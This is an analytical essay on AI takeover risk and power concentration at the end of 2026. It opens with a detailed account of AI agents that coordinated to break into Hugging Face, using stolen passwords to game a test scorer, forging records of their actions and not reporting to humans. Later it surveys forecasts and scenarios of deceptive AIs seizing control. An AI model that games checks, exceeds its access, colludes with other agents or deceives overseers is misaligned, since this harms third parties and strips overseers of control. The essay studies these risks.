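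Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they were reluctant to rely on this method. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have passed immediately. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

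The attack grew quickly on 11 July, after agents found a way into some of Hugging Face's systems. Many of the agents, including the leading organisers, stopped running early the next day, for reasons METR couldn't establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI discovered what had happened only a week later, by which time agents had also broken into some of its own research computers.

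### How the agents divided the work

The agent that started the board was running low on its computation budget. It passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent became the main organiser, and METR estimates that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients split up their assignments and passed the parts on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the organiser.

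The organiser didn't rule the group, and its share of assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to about 5 percent two days later as others took over coordinating the attack. Different agents searched for passwords, tested possible attacks or looked after shared files. They developed rules under which files had owners and any agent could veto a plan or ask the others to wait. Once, when a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner thanked the teammate after returning.

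The rules often failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. OpenAI describes agents that overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. The group could do things no single agent could, but it fell far short of the perfect cooperation that some arguments about superintelligence assume.

It also had a problem with trust, because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one accidentally posted as another and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published the keys needed to check their signatures. A signature can prove who made a promise but not that the promise is sincere. One agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

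These agents could cooperate without binding promises because they had little to divide. One agent's success didn't lower another's score, and a way of cheating the scorer that worked for one agent would probably work for the others. METR found only a few explicit trades, and most agents shared their discoveries freely. AIs that had taken over an economy would have to decide who got the chips, the land and the power stations, and in the models of coalitions, agreements break down over such divisions.

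Some agents went further than sharing. Certain experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task, so the organiser appointed recruiters to find volunteers. They approached agents that were nearly out of budget or believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer. Several volunteers ended their own runs by taking part. Other agents put their own tasks first. One devised a risky experiment but cancelled its own version minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score greater than the likely benefit.

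Such sacrifices don't require much concern for others. Suppose an agent has a 5 percent chance of passing, and giving it up would raise the chances of 200 other agents by one percentage point each. The others would gain two passes on average, so the sacrifice is worthwhile to the agent if it values another's pass at more than 2.5 percent of its own. An AI in a good position would need a much stronger reason to risk it for a conspiracy.

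About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had its own task and score, so in principle they had separate aims. Their cooperation is evidence for the common assumption that copies of an AI will work together even when nobody has given them a shared goal.

The July agents coordinated without instructions, but they had practised cooperating a good deal during training. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company trains its models to work together through an official tool. It believes the habit spread to unofficial channels, and that further training then rewarded it. In one of the training runs behind the main model, the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply. Agents from rival companies wouldn't have practised together, and nobody knows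 whether they would have relied on the same board.

### Who held back

Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in. METR found one that refused completely because it considered the activity malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen passwords.

An objection from one agent could restrain the others. One agent, which had found a way to send emails, asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first obeyed. The second agent's scruples were real but selective, since it had itself found some of the passwords that made the attack possible.

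Many of the others knew they were going beyond their task. One wrote that attacking outside systems was out of bounds, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks a lot like the copying in Vaid's experiments, although METR couldn't rerun the incident without the peers to see how much they mattered.

METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought about telling a human. It found between three and six, and none of them told one. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to report and didn't look for one. This is evidence against the idea that AIs will inform on each other spontaneously. It doesn't test the proposal to reward informers, because nobody had offered these agents a reward or told them whom to contact. In Vaid's experiments, the instructions explained how to report an impossible task, and some agents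 reported it every time.

### What the agents wanted

METR had an AI classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared computers, accounts or passwords | 66 |
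| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or earlier attempts was the main reason for about 30. The agents broke into a company to get a better test score, and none of the categories involves lasting control, an income or hostility to humans.

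That is less reassuring than it sounds, because two-thirds of these agents wanted computers, accounts or passwords even though their goal was only a test score. This fits PauseAI's argument that power helps with almost any goal. OpenAI adds that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for whatever might be useful to the group. An agent that only wants to do well on a test has little reason to keep what it takes afterward, but one with a permanent job, such as running a company, might have a reason to keep it indefinitely.

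The agents also tried to hide what they had done, mostly from the automated scorer rather than from people. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false records of an agent's own actions. All the false records METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to review it. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. This could have made the agents look better organised or better intentioned than they were.

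Commenters under the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also objected that the investigators couldn't run the main model and that OpenAI had limited their questions. In particular, the investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters more to the question of takeover than anything the agents said about the scorer.

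### Whether the attack was a step towards takeover

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident feels to her more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved one agent that edited a test or looked up an answer.

She expects the next stage to happen inside an AI company. A hidden group of agents could recruit newer, more capable models, weaken the systems meant to detect it, and gradually gain control of the company's work. If governments and armies had come to depend on those models by then, the group might be able to seize power. In late August 2026, she thought agents would probably be able to set up such a group within six months.

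"Halfway" is hard to interpret because there is no scale for measuring how far editing a test is from ruling the world. Cotra's stages also require abilities and motives that the July agents hardly showed. The group of AIs she describes would have to hide from people for months or years and stay together when it had something valuable to divide. The July agents posted their plans where OpenAI could later read them, and most of them stopped after a few days.

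The evidence is stronger on whether a group can outlast its members. OpenAI's agents had been using improvised boards since May. The company wiped the main one in early July while repairing the software behind it, and agents built another within about two days. Later agents found the July board and adopted its system of signatures. If newer models can join an existing group this easily, Cotra's second stage doesn't require any single agent to survive for long.

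Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, sees the incident as more a systems problem than an alignment problem, and dislikes accounts that describe the agents as giddy or self-sacrificing. This view has some merit, since better isolation would have kept the agents apart, and solvable tasks would have given them less reason to look for each other. OpenAI also found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its models' tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

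Isolating agents would help much less in an economy run by AIs, because companies will deliberately connect them to bank accounts, factories and each other. People would then have to notice harmful cooperation among a lot of ordinary cooperation. Matthew Barnett expects them to notice in time. At OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the security problem in early July didn't realise what the boards were for, and the company restarted the tests.

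## The AI industry and the law at the end of 2026

An AI could impose its aims on everyone only if it got far ahead of its rivals and the law failed to stop it. At the end of 2026 no developer had an obvious lead of that size, although the best evidence is confidential. Governments could still punish individual companies, but they had few binding rules that covered all the leading ones.

### How close the leading developers are

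Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the most capable AI models, with little difference between them. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. The firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's best model 65 points, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's and Google's best within about five points of that. Meta's Muse Wonder scores 44, according to the firm's November article on Muse Ember, a cheaper Meta model.

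| Developer | Model | Score | Month in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | About 62 | November |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | November |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | October |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | 44 | November |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | 32 | October |

The lead changes quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Google overtook it within days, and Anthropic had regained the lead by 17 November. In October, five developers each had the best score on at least one of the nine tests. One of them was Moonshot, a Chinese company whose overall score was 12 points below the leader's.

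Which model leads also depends on the measure. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that Google was closer to the front than at any time since February. A month later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

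Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are roughly three to seven months behind the leading models. Raschka (2026) measured how long they took to match the leading models' earlier scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The cybersecurity lag matters more for a takeover, because cyberattacks are probably the fastest way to disable a rival.

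These estimates depend on the choice of tests. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis changed its index, and it was 26 counting only models whose weights people could already download. More than half of the new index uses private questions or answers. Some open-weight models may have scored closer to the leader on the old index because their training data included public test questions.

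### Who has the computing power

How much computing a model uses affects its score about as much as which company made it. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between Anthropic's best model and Muse Wonder. A developer with a small lead in model quality and far more chips could therefore have a large advantage.

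So far, though, Alphabet (Google's parent company) is the only one of the biggest spenders with a model near the top of the index. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Not all of this money will go to AI chips, but most of the new computing power will belong to these four companies and a few others.

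Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, some of which compete with them. This limits what either could do with a lead over its rivals, since the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. It would also limit an AI that had taken over its developer but not the developer's suppliers. The limit would disappear if the AI took over the suppliers too, or if they came to depend on it too heavily to switch it off.

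### Whether Anthropic is speeding up

The scores show where developers stand now, but a leader that is speeding up could still widen its lead. The best evidence on whether a leader is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

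The published evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| What METR estimated | Size of the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise METR |
| Growth of index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
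| The same growth under other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same growth when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

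METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI still can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers see signs that it may soon.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work researchers do. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

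1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and only methods have sped up, methods must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally and only the work has sped up, the increase in work has to be the square of the increase in methods, or four to nine times.
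3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase has to keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This is strikingly close to Cotra's answer, but it isn't strong confirmation, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them and her answer depends heavily on her assumptions. For example, if experiments mattered less than researchers' work, a much smaller increase in work would be enough.

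METR examined only Anthropic, so its estimate doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its competitors. OpenAI is speeding up its research too. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Nobody has published an estimate comparable to METR's of how much this speeds up OpenAI's overall progress.

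Even if every developer sped up equally, a head start would be worth more. At twice the old pace, a three-month lead would give a company as much advantage as a six-month lead did before.

The speed-up may also apply only to certain kinds of work. METR measured tasks with clear answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did much worse in other METR tests that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI trying to take over an economy would face many problems of this kind, such as deciding whom to trust and when to act.

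### What outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this information could help other developers speed up. The removal is understandable if the information is as useful as Anthropic believes, but the public has to trust METR's judgement as a result. METR didn't accept payment from Anthropic, though one team member was offered a job there and turned it down. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

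Anthropic's public statements may have lagged behind what it knew. In a document published in August, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private figures.

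The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

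Public models understate the leaders' position because the leaders use better models internally. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that anyone looking only at public models could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress. Including the internal models makes the acceleration much clearer and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was also unreleased, so outsiders couldn't have tested it beforehand.

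Developers can also run far more copies of a model than their customers can, and for longer. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks the companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their AIs as members of the public do. That figure is rough, but even a factor of 100 would let a company attempt projects that no customer could afford.

The lag between public releases can understate how far a competitor is behind. Suppose a leading developer finishes a model three months before releasing it, and a competitor matches the released version 93 days after the release. The competitor is then about six months behind the leader's internal work, unless it also has an unreleased model. Outsiders know too little about either developer to correct for this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that even METR, which saw performance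 data for unreleased models, didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic's full evidence. A legislature that saw the same evidence from all the leading developers would know much better than the public whether one of them was pulling ahead of the others.

### Governments and companies in court

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much pressure a government can put on a leading developer. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to national security.

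Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

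The case suggests that governments still have power over the world's most capable AI companies, because a government punished one of them, Anthropic. But the punishment didn't stop Anthropic from taking first place on the index or selling shares to the public. The government was also trying to remove limits on how it could use AI, so a state with power over developers won't necessarily use that power to make AI safer.

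California's lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to the question of takeover. The state sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which it calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Developers will have a stronger reason to isolate and monitor their agents if California wins, but if it loses, they may conclude that they won't have to pay when their agents break into other companies.

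The European Union has a broader law, the AI Act, but has postponed an important part of it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, will now start in December 2027 and August 2028. The first group was originally due in August 2026, so the delay is 16 months. If AI progresses twice as fast as before, it will change as much in those 16 months as it used to in 32.

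Europe is still regulating AI despite the delay. Its ban on apps that create fake nude images took effect on time in December 2026, and the Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. But the delayed high-risk duties were meant to cover many of the jobs in which AIs could gain influence over people's lives, and companies will give AI more of those jobs before the duties apply.

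International agreements are even weaker. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, and an agreement without the two countries that host nearly all the leading developers can't do much to stop a race between them.

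### Why power over companies may not extend to AIs

Courts can punish Anthropic or OpenAI for disobeying them because both companies need things the law protects. Each has bank accounts, contracts, staff who could go to prison, and shareholders who would sell if it lost its licence to operate. Each also relies on the police and courts to stop others from stealing its models.

An AI that runs on its developer's computers depends on the same things indirectly. A court could order the company to switch it off, and the company could obey if it still knew where all the copies were and could shut them down. Today's cases are fairly good evidence about AIs in this position. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that has its own chips and power supply, or that can take what it needs without a contract, because a court would have no licence to revoke and nobody to imprison.

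In the Pentagon case, the government treated Anthropic as a risk because the company could influence its models. If a company had lost that ability, designating it a risk would not change the AI's behaviour. The government would have to act against the AI in some other way, such as by cutting its power or using an AI of its own.

Courts are also far too slow to stop a takeover already in progress. Agents attacked Hugging Face over a few days in July, and California sued four months later. That is quick for a complicated lawsuit, and fast enough to influence how a company behaves next year.

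The best reply is that the law could prevent a takeover even if it wouldn't work during one. Developers decide how to train AIs, how much access to give them and how closely to watch them, and they make those decisions while they are still subject to the courts. Lawsuits, inspections and required tests could make those decisions safer. Laws that apply before AIs can do without companies therefore matter much more than laws that would apply only afterwards. A postponed rule may take effect too late to be useful, even if governments enforce it.

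### Who owns and controls the leading developers

For now, people own the companies that own the AIs. Ownership gives them a claim on the companies' income, but at the leading developers it often gives them little say in how the company is run.

Anthropic's share offering, which it filed for in October and completed in November, separates the two almost completely. Fortune describes the structure in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026):

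- **Public shareholders** can share in the profits but have almost no control.
- **The Long-Term Benefit Trust** elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic shares.
- **The seven co-founders** hold one special share through a joint company. It carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else.

Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the number of founders in the joint company stays below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

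OpenAI separates income from control differently from Anthropic, but there too a small group can control the company without owning most of it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 percent of the business and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. New investment may have changed these percentages.

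A public wealth fund that bought Anthropic shares to give everyone a stake in AI could collect income from them, but it would have almost no votes. Citizens who owned the shares personally would be in the same position. They could benefit if Anthropic became enormously profitable, which is better than being unable to invest, but they would depend on seven founders and a few trustees to look after their interests.

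Concentrated control could make a company safer if the people in charge resist pressure from investors to move too fast. But it also leaves fewer people for an AI to deceive or replace. If Anthropic's AIs did most of its research and wrote most of the reports its board reads, the trustees could keep every legal power they have today and still struggle to tell whether they controlled the company.

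### What AIs can own

No country is known to let an AI own property in its own name. Some American states have ruled it out by passing laws against legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that some robots might become "electronic persons" with legal responsibilities, but the EU never turned this into law. Any money an AI earns today legally belongs to a person or a company.

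An AI might still control property that it can't own. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires company directors to be human, but other kinds of business have looser rules. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up such a business and write its founding agreement so that software makes all the decisions. No court seems to have tested whether this would work.

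*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for this situation, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. AIs would run it, but identifiable humans would have to own it. This is more cautious than Salib and Goldstein's earlier proposal to give AIs rights of their own, because the profits would still belong to people.

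The proposal grew out of the difficulty of determining which AI did something. In the article's example, a man asks an AI to improve his home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself and consults AIs from several other companies. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because one of the AIs used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

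A-corps would use digital keys to keep track of what each of their AIs is allowed to do. The human owner would give a master key to an AI manager, which could then give other AIs more limited permissions. One might be allowed to look at the network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A bank or supplier would check an AI's permission before dealing with it. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the permission back to the A-corp and its owner, however many AIs were involved.

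Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence AIs directly. An A-corp that had to pay damages would have less money and computing power to spend on its AIs' goals, so the AIs would have a reason to be careful. But this only deters an AI that cares about the A-corp's future. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because a manager that trusted the wrong ones would lose resources. Badly organised A-corps would go bankrupt, and those that survived would each behave more like a single agent with consistent aims.

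Arbel and colleagues expect a successful A-corp's goals to match those of its top AI managers, which might differ from the owner's. A manager with the master key could spend the money on anything. The owner's stake would then depend on the owner noticing a problem and taking back the key in time. Owners of ordinary companies face a similar problem with human managers, but those managers can't copy themselves or move a fortune in seconds.

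A-corps could also make it easier for AIs to form coalitions. Secret conspiracies are fragile because their members have to trust each other. AIs from several developers could reduce that problem by pooling their resources in one A-corp and relying on courts to enforce its contracts. But the coalition would have a registered owner, and humans could make enforceable contracts with it too.

The proposal wouldn't cover AIs that stay outside the system. OpenAI's agents used stolen passwords to get into Hugging Face. An AI that steals computing power doesn't need a bank to recognise its signature. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary adoption wouldn't be enough and that governments may eventually have to require A-corps for capable agents.

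## Forecasts and scenarios of who ends up in control

Forecasters of advanced AI usually estimate when it will arrive or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Few estimate who would be in control afterwards, and those who do often answer different questions. Some assume that AIs will obey their owners and ask which humans would benefit, while others ask whether AIs will obey anyone.

### What the estimates cover

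One detailed estimate puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent. It comes from *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter.

The 23 percent figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AIs reliably do what the people controlling them intend, so it excludes AI takeover. The overall forecast is that figure multiplied by the chance that both assumptions hold. If that chance were 50 percent, the result would be about 12 percent. The remaining 77 percent also includes bad outcomes, such as futures run by 30 people or by a ruling class of a thousand.

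The post combines its author's direct guess at the answer with the result of a simple model based on more specific guesses. Such a model can keep guesses consistent with each other but can't make them accurate, and the post gives wide ranges.

In most of these futures, the person who takes control already runs a country. The post considers two routes likeliest: an autocratic state builds better AI than its democratic rivals, or a democracy's elected leader joins forces with one of the top AI developers. Routes involving the head of an AI company add up to only about 8 of the 23 points, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could step in. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* likewise considers a private company less likely than a state project or an international one to become a de facto world government.

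The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports this view, because the government punished a leading developer that refused its terms. But a government can't stop something it doesn't know about. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people could get sole access to the most capable AI, or give AIs secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Companies already keep their best models to themselves, and METR's public report on Anthropic leaves out much of the evidence. If governments know as little as the public does, 8 points may be too low.

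Paul Christiano worries about AIs that stop obeying people. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

In *My views on "doom"* (2023), Christiano's best guesses were a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover and a 46 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. These estimates can be consistent with his doubts in 2014 that any small group could get far ahead of everyone else. If many companies train AIs in the same flawed way, AIs could take over without any one company having a large lead.

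Surveys cover more people but ask vaguer questions. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median answer was a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents estimated the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10 percent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the total for all the ways. The answers evidently depended a lot on the wording.

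People who focus on existential risks give higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 of them gave a median probability of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They know the arguments well, but many probably chose this field because they already found them convincing.

| Estimate | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| nonplus, 2026 | Fewer than 25 people control the future, given superintelligence this century and obedient AIs | 23% |
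| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% or 10% (medians) |
| Existential-risk specialists, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) |

The first two numbers are almost the same, but they refer to futures that can't both happen. Neither survey distinguishes between control by one AI and control by several, or between humans dying and humans living comfortably without power. No large survey seems to have asked about either distinction.

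In *Possible Futures*, Borretti (2026) considers how many superintelligences there will be, but only if they follow their operators' intentions. In that case, one superintelligence leads to a world state, a few lead to concentrated power, and many lead to a standoff he calls "MAD World", after mutually assured destruction. If AIs are misaligned, he considers only whether that is fatal for humans. He leaves out the possibility that several misaligned AIs might fight each other, compete for human allies, or make a deal. *AI 2027* is mostly about such a deal.

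### The two endings of AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the essayist Scott Alexander and three co-writers published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In their story, an American company, OpenBrain, uses AIs to automate its own research and pulls ahead of its American competitors, with a Chinese company, DeepCent, close behind. OpenBrain's staff then find signs that their best model, Agent-4, has been deceiving them and wants to build a successor that serves its own aims. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

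In the race ending, the committee votes six to four to carry on because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 and gradually wins the American government's trust. China comes to depend just as heavily on DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. Both countries build robot armies until war seems close, and their AIs then propose a peace treaty.

Under the treaty, the two AIs design a joint successor called Consensus-1, and both countries replace their chips with new ones that run only this system. Consensus-1 enforces a compromise that gives each AI a share of resources in proportion to its power and gives humans nothing, although people believe it will protect both nations. For a while people live comfortably on what the robots produce. In 2030 Consensus-1 needs the space they occupy and kills them with biological weapons.

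In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to stop and investigate. Outside researchers prove that Agent-4 has been lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company goes back to an older model and trains new ones that reason in writing people can read. The government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors, which keeps it ahead of China, and the company builds an aligned superintelligence.

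In this ending too, the American and Chinese AIs agree on a joint AI to enforce a treaty. DeepCent's AI is still misaligned, but it is weaker than the American one and betrays the Chinese government in return for some resources in deep space. That government later falls in a bloodless coup, and ordinary people become very rich.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's decision | Keep using Agent-4 | Shut it down and retrain |
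| American AI | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Chinese AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Who gains from the deal | The two AIs | Humans, plus a share for the Chinese AI |
| Human stake | None, and nearly everyone dies | High incomes, with a few people holding most of the power |

Humans therefore keep a share only in the slowdown ending, because one of the AIs negotiating the deal is on their side and can check it when they can't. The treaty works in much the same way in both endings. The Chinese government's fate in the slowdown ending illustrates the risk of having an untrustworthy AI as one's only negotiator.

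The good ending depends on luck. Two committee members have to vote differently, the retraining has to work within months, and OpenBrain's lead has to be long enough to survive the delay. Kokotajlo and his co-writers didn't recommend this path, and they made alignment easier in it than they expected. If the committee's ten members kept final control over the AI, the good ending would also count as extreme concentration of power under the definition of control by fewer than 25 people.

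Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains why something like the race ending might happen even if the two AIs had different goals. Each country would come to depend on AI for its military because nothing else could protect it from other countries' AI. Developers would probably train all these systems in similar ways, which could give them similar reasons to undermine human control. A country that noticed the problem might not dare to switch off its own AI while its rival's was still running.

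### Objections to the story

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the AI 2027 scenario's race ending makes humans implausibly helpless. In that ending, technology can cure most diseases by 2029, yet people can't stop a virus a year later. He thinks they would have air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, and sensors that detect new infections early. If such defences are possible, he argued, spreading them widely is safer than helping one well-meaning project get far ahead of everyone else.

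This objection is strong if an AI attacks while people still run their own defences. It is weaker against Consensus-1, which controls the chips in both countries and so could probably switch off the sensors before releasing anything. To stop Consensus-1, Buterin's defences would have to work independently of it.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a blogger called titotal, criticizes the calculations behind the forecast's dates. In one version of the model, each doubling in the length of task that AIs can complete takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many fit into 50 months, so the model predicts extremely capable AI within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI is today. A later date would give people more time to prepare for the forecast's endings, though the critique doesn't show that those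 endings are wrong.

The story also puts one American company far ahead, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are almost level at the end of 2026. A deal between two AIs might fail if a third could expose it or demand a share, although three similar AIs might find it easy to agree.

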